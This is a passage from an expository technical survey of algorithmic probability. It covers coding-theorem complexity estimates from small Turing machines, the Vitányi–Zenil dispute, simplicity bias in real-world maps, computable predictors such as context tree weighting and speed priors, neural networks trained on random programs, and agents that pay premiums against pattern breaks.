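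Among strings of the same length, those that people would call simpler are mostly more frequent. Of the seven-bit strings, 0000000 and 1111111 are the most frequent. Next come runs with a different symbol at one end, then 0101010 and 1010101, and irregular strings such as 1110100 come last. Some longer patterns also get lower complexity estimates than shorter irregular strings. A string of 41 alternating symbols gets an estimate of 33.1 bits, while the irregular 13-bit string 0011110001011 gets 39.1.

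The tie between 00 and 01 follows from the format of the machines, though Soler-Toscano and colleagues suggest that the strings may be too short to differ in complexity. The last step writes a symbol and halts, and changing that symbol affects nothing else, so for every machine that prints 00 and halts on the right-hand cell, there is one that prints 01 and halts there. The symmetries between left and right and between 0 and 1 give the same match for machines that halt on the left-hand cell. A format in which the machine halted without writing need not produce this tie.

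Because the machines have to halt, the frequencies predict no better than K does. In the four-state table, 0000000 is less than twice as frequent as 0000001. Predicting the next symbol after six zeros from these two frequencies gives a 35% probability of a one, compared with 12.5% under Laplace's rule. The runs are also far too short to test whether break probabilities peak at simple numbers such as 2^20.

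The highest estimate in the five-state table, 39.06 bits, corresponds to only 24 of about 1.4·10^13 halting runs. Four of the five states can swap names without changing the output, so every machine that uses all its states has 4! = 24 versions. The estimate for such a string therefore comes from essentially one machine.

To check how much harm the limit of 500 steps could do, Soler-Toscano and colleagues ran a random sample of 12.3 billion machines for up to 5,000 steps, and only 50 of them halted after step 500. They fitted an exponential curve to the running times and estimated the proportion of late halts at about 6·10^(−173). Their sample contradicts this, since 50 in 12.3 billion is about 4·10^(−9). The difference does not matter for frequent strings, but in the full count the sample implies around 160,000 missing outputs, enough to change the order of strings that were output only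 24 times each.

### How well the tables agree

The estimates change little between three and five states, which matters because they would be of little use if they depended strongly on the number of states. Delahaye and Zenil found that the 128 strings produced by three-state machines are in the same order when ranked by their frequency among four-state machines, except for 17 strings, none of which moves by more than 20 places. Between four and five states, the rank correlation over 1,832 strings is 0.93 (1 would mean the same order), and one set of frequencies accounts for 99.2% of the variance in the other.

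Much of this agreement comes from string length. The three-state table is sorted by length with a single exception, so any other table that ranks short strings highly will agree with it. The 99.2% figure depends almost entirely on the few shortest strings, whose frequencies are thousands of times larger than the rest. Comparing the order of strings of equal length is a stricter test. The same seven-bit strings come first and last in the four-state and five-state tables, but the group containing 0000011 rises from 17th to 7th.

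The estimates differ by up to 5.0 bits between the two tables, and by up to 2.8 bits for the most frequent quarter of the strings. Soler-Toscano and colleagues consider these differences small, and treat them as an estimate of the constant by which complexities on two machines can differ. But five bits is a factor of 32 in probability, and is more than the whole range of the seven-bit strings in the four-state table, which lie between 18.0 and 21.6 bits.

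*Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) checked the estimates against the smallest number of table entries a machine needs to print each string. The mean estimate rises steadily from 2.5 bits for strings that need one entry to 37.6 bits for those that need ten, and the correlation is 0.81 after correcting for length. Much of this correlation comes from the count itself, because a machine that leaves an entry unused appears 22 times as often, though the paper takes the correlation as evidence that the estimates measure program size.

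### Longer strings

The number of machines grows faster than exponentially with the number of states, so running them all soon becomes impossible. One extension allows more symbols. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) reports on a sample of machines with four states and four symbols, in which 231 billion halting runs produced 165 million different string patterns.

For long strings, Zenil and his colleagues use the block decomposition method. They cut the string into short blocks, take the estimate for each different block from the table, and add the logarithm of the number of times it occurs:

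estimate = Σ [−log₂ D(block) + log₂ (number of occurrences)], summed over the different blocks.

A string of 4,096 zeros consists of 1,024 copies of the block 0000. Its estimated complexity is 17.9 bits, with 7.9 for the block and 10 for the number of copies. This is plausible because a program needs both. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (Zenil, 2020) describes the result as a candidate upper bound on complexity.

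The formula does not give an upper bound, because it ignores the order of the blocks. For a string made of 512 copies of 0000 and 512 copies of 1111, the estimate is 33.9 bits in any order. A short program can print the string if all the zeros come first, but there are about 2^1019 possible orders, and most of them need a program of about 1,000 bits.

### Vitányi's critique and Zenil's reply

In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020), Paul Vitányi, co-author of a standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, argues that nothing justifies applying the coding theorem to these counts. He does not object to trying to compute K for particular strings, which the theory allows.

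Vitányi's main point concerns the constant that bounds the theorem's error. The experiments deal with complexities of a few dozen bits at most, but the theorem's proof needs a program that decodes a complicated code, and Vitányi believes this program takes far more than 100 bits. He doesn't calculate its length, and the actual error could be much smaller than the constant. But nobody has proved a useful limit on the error for these strings, so the theorem does not rule out an error of 20 bits in an estimate of 20 bits.

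The constant in the theorem is the same for all strings, but it only bounds the error, which may be three bits for one string and zero for another. That difference would be enough to reverse the order of most pairs of seven-bit strings, contrary to Delahaye and Zenil's argument that a shared constant should not affect the order.

Vitányi also asks whether the experiments correspond to a suitable reference machine. Complexities on two machines are guaranteed to differ by at most a constant only if both machines are what he calls optimal, and not every universal machine is. Suppose a machine accepts a program only if it is written twice in a row. The machine can still compute anything computable, but all complexities double, so the difference from an ordinary machine grows without limit. He sees no proof that the collection of small machines behaves like an optimal one.

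He also objects to a formula in a later paper from the same line of research. As he reads it, machine number i has weight 1/i, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, although the values of m must add up to at most 1. The tables above do not have this problem, since their frequencies add up to 1 for each number of states.

No theorem connects the output frequencies of small machines with m as the number of states increases. Soler-Toscano and colleagues write that the invariance and coding theorems guarantee that the frequencies converge to m, but both theorems are about programs weighted by length on a single universal machine, not a count that gives all n-state machines equal weight. The frequency of the output 1 has fallen with every additional state, from 0.5 to 0.328, 0.250, 0.205 and 0.175, and the theorems don't determine where it will stop.

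In his reply, Zenil concedes most of the theoretical points. He says the method does not prove that the reference machine is optimal, that the constant is under control or that the ranking is robust. It assumes that the constant is too small to disturb the ranking, and he regards this as a question for experiments. He cites as evidence the agreement between results from different machine sizes and the correlation with rankings from other models of computation, such as cellular automata. He considers machines like Vitányi's artificial, and says it is an open question whether any natural choice of machine fails to be optimal. He adds that compression programs also have an unknown constant, are ineffective on strings shorter than 1,000 bits, and detect little besides repetition.

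The last argument is fair as a comparison between tools, and the tables may well be the best tool available for ranking short strings. The agreement between different models of computation is also real evidence, since the theory did not require it, but it supports only a limited conclusion. People designed all these models to be simple, and Müller's results on relabelling suggest that the models may agree because they all reflect their designers' idea of simplicity. Vitányi concludes that the method is "only suggestive", and the reply does not contradict him.

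He prefers methods with a guarantee. If the data come from a known class of models, a program can approximate K so that the probability of an error above k bits falls exponentially with k. Another method computes, for any string, a fairly short list of programs that is certain to contain one of nearly minimal length, but it cannot identify which one.

### Why computable maps give only an upper bound

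One half of the coding theorem does apply to the tables. With a fixed step limit, a short program can compute all the frequencies, so −log₂ D(x) is an upper bound on K(x), up to a constant. But −log₂ D(x) can be much larger than K(x). No five-state machine in the count prints more than 49 symbols, so a run of 50 ones has a frequency of zero, even though a universal machine has a short program for it.

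The same asymmetry appears in any computable map, meaning a procedure that turns every input into an output and always finishes. Let f be such a map on inputs of n bits, and let P(x) be the fraction of the 2^n inputs that produce x. A program that contains f and n can apply f to every input and so calculate P exactly. It can then give each output a codeword of at most −log₂ P(x) + 1 bits, because lengths of this size satisfy Kraft's inequality. Therefore

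K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(f, n) + O(1), or equivalently P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + K(f, n) + O(1)).

If the map is simple, a complex output cannot be probable.

The lower bound on m(x) has no counterpart here, because it requires a machine that can run the shortest program for x, and f may not be able to. For example, if f copies its input and the inputs are 1,000 bits long, every output has probability 2^(−1,000), even the extremely simple run of 1,000 zeros.

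Kraft's inequality limits how often a random input produces an output that is much less probable than its complexity suggests. Since the values 2^(−K(x)) add up to at most 1, the outputs whose probability is less than 2^(−Δ) times 2^(−K(x)) have a total probability below 2^(−Δ). For Δ = 10, that is less than one in a thousand. Most of the possible outputs may still be of this kind.

Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis turned the upper bound into a practical rule in 2018. They replaced K(x) with an estimate K̃(x) based on compression, and wrote the bound as P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b). One can often estimate a from the number of possible outputs, and b is zero by default. They found that many maps from science follow the rule and that the most probable outputs are all simple, which they called simplicity bias. They also found many simple outputs with probabilities far below the bound.

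### Simple outputs that are rare

These outputs are the subject of a preprint by Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), *Low Complexity, Low Probability Patterns and Consequences for Algorithmic Probability Applications*, which examines four data sets:

- 30-bit outputs of a finite state transducer, a very limited computer with a fixed number of internal states and no further memory
- economic and social time series from the World Bank, converted to 16 bits that show whether each value is above or below the series' mean
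- the folded shapes that a program predicts for a million random RNA sequences of 35 nucleotides
- the ups and downs of polynomial curves with random coefficients.

In all four, the most probable output at each level of complexity has a probability near the bound, and other outputs of the same complexity have probabilities far below it. In the transducer data, almost every level of complexity includes outputs with probabilities as low as about 10^(−8).

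To measure the effect, Alaskandarani and Dingle drew 10,000 pairs of outputs and predicted that the simpler output in each pair would be more probable, guessing at random if the two were equally complex. They drew the pairs in two ways, by choosing random inputs and by picking from the list of outputs with equal probability.

| Data | Correct, outputs of random inputs | Correct, outputs chosen evenly |
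|---|---|---|
| Transducer | 79% | 63% |
| Time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA shapes | 78% | 71% |
| Polynomials | 82% | 73% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. The figures in the second column are lower, as the argument from Kraft's inequality suggests, because an even choice picks more of the rare outputs. They are probably too high for all but the transducer, since the samples from the other three miss many rare outputs. Rare simple outputs cause only part of the shortfall from 100%. Ties also contribute, and are common because the complexity estimate takes few different values.

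A flaw in the complexity estimate cannot easily explain why some simple outputs are rare. Overlooking a regularity would make an output look too complex, which would place it above the bound instead of below it. Incomplete sampling is not the cause either, since rare simple outputs also appear in maps where researchers have run every possible input, such as the map for RNA sequences of 15 nucleotides. Too coarse a complexity measure could contribute by grouping strings of different complexity together.

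Alaskandarani and Dingle think that many of these outputs are easy to describe but hard for the particular map to produce. In the time series, 0000000011111111 is about 1,000 times as probable as 1111111011111111, although both have the same estimated complexity. Any steadily growing series produces the first string, while the second requires a single value so low that it pulls the mean below all the others. Similarly, a symmetrical RNA shape with many isolated bonds has a short description but is unstable.

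They also propose a more general mechanism. If an output consists of roughly independent parts, it resembles a series of tosses of a biased coin. If the coin shows a one with probability 0.9, a string of a hundred ones has a probability of about 2.7·10^(−5) and a string of a hundred zeros has a probability of 10^(−100), although the two strings are equally simple. Among transducer and RNA strings of the same complexity, those with more ones are rarer, with correlations as strong as −0.95 for the transducer and −0.84 for RNA. The time series and polynomials show no such linear trend.

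Strings that switch often between 0 and 1 are also rarer in all four data sets, at least at some levels of complexity. Alaskandarani and Dingle conjecture that natural systems tend to stay as they are because change takes energy. The evidence is thin, since they report only correlations that were statistically significant or stronger than −0.4. They don't claim to explain why the scatter of probabilities has the same triangular shape in so many unrelated maps.

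They conclude that we should expect rare simple outputs by default in real-world applications, where few processes run arbitrary programs. They argue that this weakens the case for preferring simple hypotheses and means that M can greatly overestimate the probability of a simple continuation. Both points are correct for a single prediction about an unfamiliar map.

The overestimates need not hurt a forecaster much, though. Giving probability to outputs that hardly ever occur does harm only because it leaves less for the outputs that do. The upper bound implies that the expected logarithmic loss of m on one output exceeds that of a forecaster who knows P by at most K(f, n) · ln 2, up to a constant. If the same map produces a long series of outputs, P is a computable source, so the bound on M's total expected error applies. After enough outputs, M will assign low probability to the simple patterns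 that the map seldom makes.

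## Predictors that can be computed

In practice, a forecaster has to replace the universal prior M with something a program can calculate. A program can approach M(x) only from below. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024), for example, does this by limiting the length, running time and output of the programs counted. Approaching it from above would require proof that certain programs will never print x, and a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still start printing at the next one.

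M's error bound implies that no program can calculate M(x) to arbitrary accuracy. Suppose one could. A second program could then use it to build a sequence bit by bit, always adding the bit to which M gives the lower probability. M would give each bit a probability of at most about one half, so its errors would add up to infinity. But because the second program prints the whole sequence, M's errors on it can add up to at most that program's length times ln 2, which is a contradiction.

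The same construction defeats every predictor that a program can calculate. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg takes any program that reads the bits so far and guesses the next one, and defines a sequence whose every bit is the opposite of the guess. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 at the start and afterwards repeats the last bit, the opposing sequence is 101010…, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. The sequence is computable, and a program that prints it needs only a few more instructions than the predictor. Probabilistic predictions don't help much, because the opposing program can estimate the probabilities and choose the less likely symbol. M is an exception only because the sequence that opposes it is not computable.

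Legg also shows that a predictor must be at least n bits long, up to a constant, if it is to eventually stop making mistakes on every sequence that has a program of up to n bits. A predictor slightly longer than n bits can do this. It stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print for ever. It runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed enough symbols, then uses one whose output matches the data to predict the next symbol. For n = 100, writing down h takes about 114 bits. But no general method can calculate h, so the proof gives no practical way to obtain the predictor.

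According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Sterkenburg found that no computable approximation of M can have any of M's optimality properties. A computable predictor can still perform well on a restricted class of sequences, and the effect of the restriction depends on the class.

### Context tree weighting

Context tree weighting assumes that the next bit depends only on the last few bits. Each of its models is a tree whose leaves stand for recent contexts, such as "the last two bits were 10", and each leaf has its own unknown probability that the next bit is 1. *Context Tree Switching* (2011) describes the method as a double mixture, because it averages over all trees up to depth D and over all possible values of the probabilities in each tree. Simpler trees get more weight. A tree's weight is the chance of producing it by starting with a single leaf and tossing a fair coin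 to decide whether to keep each leaf or split it in two, with no splits allowed at depth D.

At each leaf, the method predicts with the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. After a zeros and b ones, the estimator gives a zero the probability (a + ½)/(a + b + 1), according to the update rule in *Adaptive Context Tree Weighting* (2012). Laplace's rule is the same except that it adds 1 to each count instead of ½. After n ones and no zeros, the estimator's break probability is therefore

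(½)/(n + 1) = 1/(2n + 2).

Averaging over trees hardly changes this. After n ones, with n larger than D, every tree predicts from a leaf whose context is a run of d ones, where d is at most D. If we treat the bits before the start as zeros, the counts at that leaf are n − d ones and no zeros. The mixture's break probability therefore lies between 1/(2n + 2) and 1/(2(n − D) + 2). With D = 24 and a million ones, these bounds differ by about 0.002%.

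The errors over the first N ones add up to

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + … + 1/(2N) = ½ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ ½ ln N + 0.29,

which grows without limit. M's total error stays below a fixed bound, which is 6.9 if the shortest program for endless ones has 10 bits.

| Length of the run | Total error, Krichevsky–Trofimov | Total error, Laplace's rule | Bound for M, 10-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
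| 2^20 | 7.2 | 13.4 | 6.9 |
| 2^30 | 10.7 | 20.4 | 6.9 |

The estimator's total exceeds M's bound only after about 590,000 ones. If the reference machine needed 50 bits to produce endless ones, exceeding the bound would take about 7·10^29 ones. The difference between a bounded and an unbounded total therefore matters little for runs of ordinary length, unless the reference machine has a very short program for endless ones.

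A run of ones is the most regular sequence possible, but it is close to the worst case for this estimator. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) gives a closed form for the probability that the estimator assigns to a whole string. For n ones, this is about 1/√(πn). After 2^20 ones it is 1/1,815, a loss of 10.8 bits. *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011) bounds the loss on any source without memory, such as a biased coin, at (2 + log₂ n)/2n bits per symbol, or 11 bits in total at this length.

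This predictor's break probability depends only on the counts, so it has no peaks. After 2^20 ones it is 4.8·10^(−7). The toy prior from the section on runs, which has a peak at 2^20, assigns a break about 1,900 times that probability at this point and about 1/540 of that probability one step later.

This smoothness comes from a class of models that cannot count beyond D. Suppose that D is 24 and the sequence repeats 100 ones and a zero for ever. In each period of 101 symbols, 77 symbols follow a context of 24 ones, and only one of these is a zero. The method settles on a break probability of 1/77 at all 77 positions and never learns when the zero is due, so its errors add up to about two in every period. M learns this pattern with a bounded total error because it includes programs that can count, and such programs also produce its peaks.

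### Charging programs for their running time

Jürgen Schmidhuber took a different approach in 2002. His speed prior keeps all programs but gives less weight to those that run slowly. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved the first general error bounds for such a prior and introduced a variant. If t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p needs to print x, the variant is

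S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

Doubling a program's running time therefore reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Schmidhuber's original version, S_Fast, comes from a search that runs each program p for up to 2^(i−ℓ(p)) steps in phase i. Up to a constant factor, it equals the same sum with 2^(−2ℓ(p)) in place of 2^(−ℓ(p)), so each extra bit of length divides a program's weight by four instead of two.

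| | Variant, S_Kt | Schmidhuber's original, S_Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in n symbols of a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | order of log n | order of log n |
| Extra loss on random sources estimable in polynomial time | at most order of √(n log n) | unknown |
| Time that suffices to approximate it for any string of length n | doubly exponential in n | exponential in n |
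| Time that suffices along a sequence printed in polynomial time | exponential | polynomial |

The logarithmic bounds follow from the argument that gives M's total error bound. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n symbols in n² steps. Then S_Kt of those symbols is at least 2^(−100)/n², which is about 2^(−140) for a million symbols. Someone who always bets on the symbol S_Kt favours therefore loses at most 139 bets, compared with 100 for M and 239 for S_Fast.

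No program can approximate either speed prior in polynomial time for all strings. If one could, the opposing sequence could also be printed in polynomial time, and the speed prior would have to predict it with few mistakes. This is a contradiction, because the sequence is built to make every prediction wrong.

Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast predicts random sources less well than S_Kt does. A remark by Grau-Moya and colleagues supports this. If each program of length ℓ has weight 4^(−ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ), the resulting prior infinitely often assigns a probability below 1/3 to the next bit in a sequence of fair coin flips. S_Fast uses the same weights, written as 2^(−2ℓ), but it also divides by running time, so the remark doesn't settle the question.

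### Whether the time penalty removes the peaks

The speed prior does little to flatten the peaks at simple numbers. A program that stops after 2^20 ones takes time to count them, but the program "print 1 for ever" also takes time to print that many. Both programs need about n steps to print n ones, so the time penalty nearly cancels when we divide S_Kt(1^n 0) by S_Kt(1^n).

No program can print n ones in fewer than n steps, so S_Kt(1^n) is at most 1/n. A program of ℓ bits that prints n ones and a zero in C·n steps contributes 2^(−ℓ)/(C·n) to S_Kt(1^n 0). When we divide this by S_Kt(1^n), the factors of n cancel, so the break probability is at least 2^(−ℓ)/C. If n is 2^20, the program can compute n quickly from the number 20, so ℓ is small and the break probability still peaks there.

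The size of C depends on how efficiently the program counts. Filan and colleagues use a breaking program of this kind in one of their proofs, and its timer takes on the order of n log n steps because it reads and writes every number from 1 to n. A counter that changes only the necessary binary digits changes about two per step on average, so it can avoid the extra factor of log n. Even the slower timer barely affects how sharply the break probability falls after 2^20 ones. If every breaking program in the toy prior ran 20 times as slowly as the constant program, the break probability at that point would drop from 1/1,079 to about 1/20,500, and the probability one step later would drop from 8.8·10^(−10) to 4.6·10^(−11), so the first would still be about a million times the second.

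The break probability is also at most 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor, as it is under M. Every program that prints n ones and a zero needs more than n steps, so S_Kt(1^n 0) is less than M(1^n 0)/n, while the constant program keeps S_Kt(1^n) above a fixed multiple of 1/n. The time penalty can remove a peak only if every short description of n takes far more than n steps to compute. This could happen for a 30-bit number that appears at the end of a calculation of 2^100 steps. Powers of two, factorials and round decimal numbers are all quick to compute, so their peaks survive.

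The same argument applies to Schmidhuber's original, with all lengths doubled. In the toy prior, doubling would lower the probability of a break from about 2^(−10) to 2^(−20) after 2^20 ones, and from about 2^(−30) to 2^(−60) after 2^20 + 1 ones. The peak would be lower, but about 10^12 times as high as its neighbour instead of 10^6 times.

The penalty does change the total loss. Since S_Kt(1^n) is at most 1/n, the logarithmic loss on n ones is at least ln n. After 2^20 ones that is 13.9 nats, compared with 7.5 for the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. Nearly all of this growing loss comes from probability that goes to neither symbol, because the constant program loses about 1/n of its weight at step n as its running time grows. Hardly any comes from probability given to a zero, because the break probabilities add up to a finite number. Rescaling the two symbols' probabilities to sum to one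 removes the loss from missing probability, and the total error on the run is then bounded.

### When the answers arrive late

The speed prior lets slow programs run to the end, but a predictor with a deadline must answer even when its calculation is unfinished. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) shows how a Solomonoff-style method can settle on wrong probabilities under such a deadline. The method must predict the output bits of a slow computation and has only k² steps for question k. It samples random machines and favours those whose earlier answers proved right, but it can check an answer only once it has had time to calculate the correct one.

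Let f be a function with values 0 and 1 such that calculating f(n) takes 2^n steps, and no faster method predicts f(n) better than treating it as a coin that shows a one with probability 1/3. Garrabrant interleaves two kinds of question. The answer to question 2k is f(2k). The answer to question 2k + 1 is one if f(2k + 1) and f(10^k) differ, and zero otherwise. The right probability of a one is 1/3 for even questions and 2 · 1/3 · 2/3 = 4/9 for odd questions, which is the chance that two such coins differ.

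Let k = 3. Question 7 is whether f(7) and f(1000) differ. The predictor has 49 steps, too few for the 128 that f(7) requires, so it should output 4/9. Question 1000 is the value of f(1000). The predictor now has a million steps, enough to compute f(7) but far fewer than the 2^1000 that f(1000) requires. Since f(7) contains no useful information about f(1000), the right probability is still 1/3.

But a machine that answered question 7 and has since calculated f(7) can work out what its answer implied about f(1000). If it outputs that implied value, it gets question 1000 right whenever it got question 7 right. If it instead guesses afresh, outputting 1 with probability 1/3, it is right with probability only 5/9. Over many such pairs, the machines that stay consistent with their earlier guesses do better, and their combined weight becomes much larger than that of the machines with the right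 probabilities. A machine that output 1 for question 7 with probability 4/9 will output 1 for question 1000 with probability 4/9 if f(7) is 0, and 5/9 if f(7) is 1. The predictor's probability keeps switching between these two values instead of approaching 1/3.

The failure affects only questions whose number is a power of ten, of which there are six in the first million, so it would barely change an average over all questions. It also depends on the answers arriving late. If the predictor learned the correct answer to question 7 before question 1000, it could combine that answer with f(7) and deduce f(1000) with certainty. M and context tree weighting receive each symbol before predicting the next, so the example does not apply to them in their usual setting.

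### Networks trained on the outputs of random programs

Training a neural network in advance on the output of random programs avoids having to run many programs for each prediction. Grau-Moya and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, did this with BrainPhoque, a universal language with seven instructions. They generated random programs, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of its output, from an alphabet of 17. The network reads the output from left to right and gives probabilities for the next symbol, and training reduces its logarithmic loss. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it can adapt to a new sequence only through the symbols it has already read.

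The normalised prior for programs within those limits has the lowest expected loss on such data. A network would therefore match this predictor if it could represent it and training found it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. They also prove that, under mild conditions, drawing program bits from another computable distribution instead of fair coin flips gives the universal prior of a different reference machine. This let them use a distribution that produced 137 times as many interesting programs, though changing the machine also changes the unknown constants.

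They tested five kinds of network, among them transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that carries a memory from one symbol to the next. Each came in three sizes, and training used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences. The measure was regret, the network's logarithmic loss minus that of a predictor that knows the true source. There were three sources of data:

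- **Context trees.** The data came from random trees of depth up to 24, for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest transformer matched its regret on sequences of 256 symbols, and the largest LSTM came close.
- **Algorithmic tasks.** The networks learned 15 tasks at once, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The largest transformer had the lowest regret by a clear margin.
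- **Random programs.** Larger networks had lower regret, and regret rose with the length of the program behind the sequence. All networks did better than a bound calculated from a shortened version of that program.

The result on context trees is the most informative because the best possible score is known there. The bound for random programs is much weaker evidence. It is based on a single program, whereas M sums over all programs that print the same output, so a network can beat the bound and still be far from M. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, transformers did badly even on the context trees, while LSTMs did best.

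Networks trained only on random programs also did better than a uniform guess on the other two sources. Transformers transferred most to the algorithmic tasks, although the gain in accuracy was small, and LSTMs transferred most to the context trees. This suggests that random programs contain generally useful patterns. But regret averaged over thousands of varied sequences does not measure a network's break probability after a run, and sequences of 256 symbols could show peaks only at small numbers such as 64 and 128.

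Later work disagrees about how far the comparison with M extends to language models. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, argue that training a model to predict the next symbol across many tasks implicitly teaches it to do Bayesian inference over the task. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) treats a language model, including its pseudo-random sampling, as a deterministic Turing machine. On that view, Legg's construction applies to it, and some computable sequence makes every one of its guesses wrong. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that a low loss does not show that a network weights programs by 2^(−length). *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) puts a preference for simplicity directly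 into the training objective for transformers, instead of into the data.

### How much a low training loss guarantees

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, make the objection about low loss precise. They assume that a network's expected logarithmic loss, on sequences drawn from the ideal mixture, exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits in total. On a particular source μ with weight w in the mixture, the network's total squared error can then exceed the mixture's by an amount of order η/w, which for the universal prior is η · 2^(K(μ)). The weighted average of this excess over all sources is at most η · ln 2.

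The worst case arises after a beginning that is improbable under the mixture. Suppose a computable sequence starts with a string to which the mixture gives probability 2^(−30). We can change a predictor so that it gives probability one half at each of the next N steps of that sequence, and leave its other predictions alone. This adds at most one bit of loss per step, and only if the string occurs, so the expected loss rises by at most N · 2^(−30) bits. With η = 0.01, N can be 10.7 million. The network then predicts one half for 10.7 million steps of a sequence that the ideal mixture predicts well, while its average loss is only a hundredth of a bit above the minimum.

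Li and Teng's upper bound on error is lower for very simple sequences. If "ones for ever" has weight 2^(−10) and η is again 0.01, the total squared error on an endless run of ones is at most about 22. The bound does not guarantee that the network predicts well after the run has broken at an ordinary number, because such a beginning is rare.

The break probabilities also have little effect on the loss. If a network trained on long sequences from the toy prior gave a break after 2^20 ones the Krichevsky–Trofimov probability instead of the much higher probability at the peak, its expected loss would rise by about 0.005 bits over the whole sequence. A low training loss would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the network had learned the peak. Li and Teng's results for finite training data also assume that test sequences are no longer than the training ones. The transformers failed on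 longer sequences, which Li and Teng leave as an open problem.

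## Agents that expect a pattern to break at simple moments

Under the toy prior from the section on runs, the break probability is about a million times higher after 2^20 ones than one step later. This difference barely changes a forecaster's running score, but an agent may act on it. Suppose an environment prints ones for ever, whatever the agent does, and before each step the agent may pay a premium c to avoid losing L if a zero comes. The payment has no other effect, so an agent that minimises expected loss pays whenever the break probability times L exceeds c, and every premium is wasted because the run never breaks.

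Suppose L = 1, c = 0.0005 and the agent uses the toy prior. Starting at n = 1, it pays after each of the first 31 ones, then only at powers of two, from 2^5 to 2^31. It makes 31 + 27 = 58 payments, at a total cost of 0.029. At 2^31 the break probability is 1/1,057, or about 0.00095. Exponents from 32 to 63 have codewords two bits longer, so at 2^32 the break probability is 1/4,223, or about 0.00024, and the agent never pays again.

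The table compares the toy prior with Laplace's rule and with the variant that gives half its weight to a coin that always shows ones.

| Premium | Toy prior: payments | Toy prior: last payment | Toy prior: total cost | Laplace's rule: payments, cost | Variant: payments, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12 | 2^7 | 0.12 | 97, 0.97 | 7, 0.07 |
| 0.0005 | 58 | 2^31 | 0.029 | 1,997, 1.00 | 42, 0.021 |
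| 0.0001 | 184 | 2^63 | 0.018 | 9,997, 1.00 | 97, 0.010 |

An agent using Laplace's rule pays for about L/c steps, so it always spends nearly as much as the full loss L before it stops. An agent using the toy prior spends far less, and only slightly more than one using the variant. Its payments are odd mainly in their timing. With one step per second and a premium of 0.0005, it would pay at every step for the first half minute and make its last payment after 68 years, having paid nothing for the previous 34.

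### A limit on costly mistakes

The agent's total spending stays below Km · ln 2 · L whatever the premium c is, where Km is the length of the shortest program for endless ones. The agent pays only when the break probability exceeds c/L, and M's errors on the run add up to at most Km · ln 2, so it pays fewer than Km · ln 2 · L/c times. If the program has 10 bits, the spending limit is 6.9 times L.

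The date of the last payment has no such limit. Let L/c = 2^b, and let g be any computable function, such as g(b) = 2^(2^b). A program can calculate g(b) from b, so K(g(b)) is at most about 2 log₂ b plus a constant. For large b this is far below b, so the break probability after g(b) ones is above c/L and the agent pays. As the premium falls, the date of the last payment under M therefore grows faster than any computable function of L/c.

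A similar limit on cost holds for any decision in which the agent's actions do not affect what it observes. Suppose each action has a loss between 0 and L that depends on the next symbol, and the agent picks the action with the lowest expected loss under M. Let e be the error at this step, which is the probability that M withholds from the symbol that comes. Call the chosen action a, and let b be the action that would have been best for that symbol. The expected loss of a is at least (1 − e) times its actual loss. The expected loss of b is at most (1 − e) times its actual loss plus e · L. Since the agent preferred a, its actual loss exceeds that of b by at most

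L · e/(1 − e).

The excess is also at most L. The smaller of these two numbers is never more than L · log₂(1/(1 − e)), and on a computable sequence the logarithms add up to at most Km. The total excess loss is therefore at most L · Km, or one full loss for each bit of the shortest program for the sequence.

Even an agent that knows the source will incur some loss if the source is random. Hutter's bound on extra mistakes has a counterpart for any losses between 0 and 1. The square root of the total expected loss under M exceeds the square root of the informed agent's total expected loss by at most √(2 · K(μ) · ln 2), up to the usual constant. For a 100-bit source, this allows an extra loss of about 1,800 if the informed agent loses 5,000, and about 53,000 if it loses 5,000,000. These figures are about twice the number of extra mistakes that the earlier bound allowed.

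Under these results, an agent can make a serious mistake at a simple moment, but it cannot make many of them. The results require a fixed maximum loss and an environment that does not react to the agent.

### Stakes that grow

Suppose that a break after n ones costs L_n, which increases with n, while the premium stays at 0.0005. If L_n = n, an uninsured agent's expected loss under the toy prior is 972 after 2^20 ones and 0.0009 one step later. After 2^30 ones it is about a million. The peaks in the break probability hardly shrink over this range, so the expected loss at the peaks grows almost as fast as L_n.

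Under the toy prior, the expected loss at the peaks does not tend to zero if the stakes grow as fast as (log₂ n)². The codeword for 2^k has a weight between 1/(4k²) and 1/k², while the stakes are k². Their product is 0.37 after 2^20 ones, 0.85 after 2^30 and 0.24 after 2^32. The agent therefore keeps paying at every power of two, and its total spending has no limit. If the stakes grow only as fast as log₂ n, the expected loss at the peaks tends to zero and the agent eventually stops paying.

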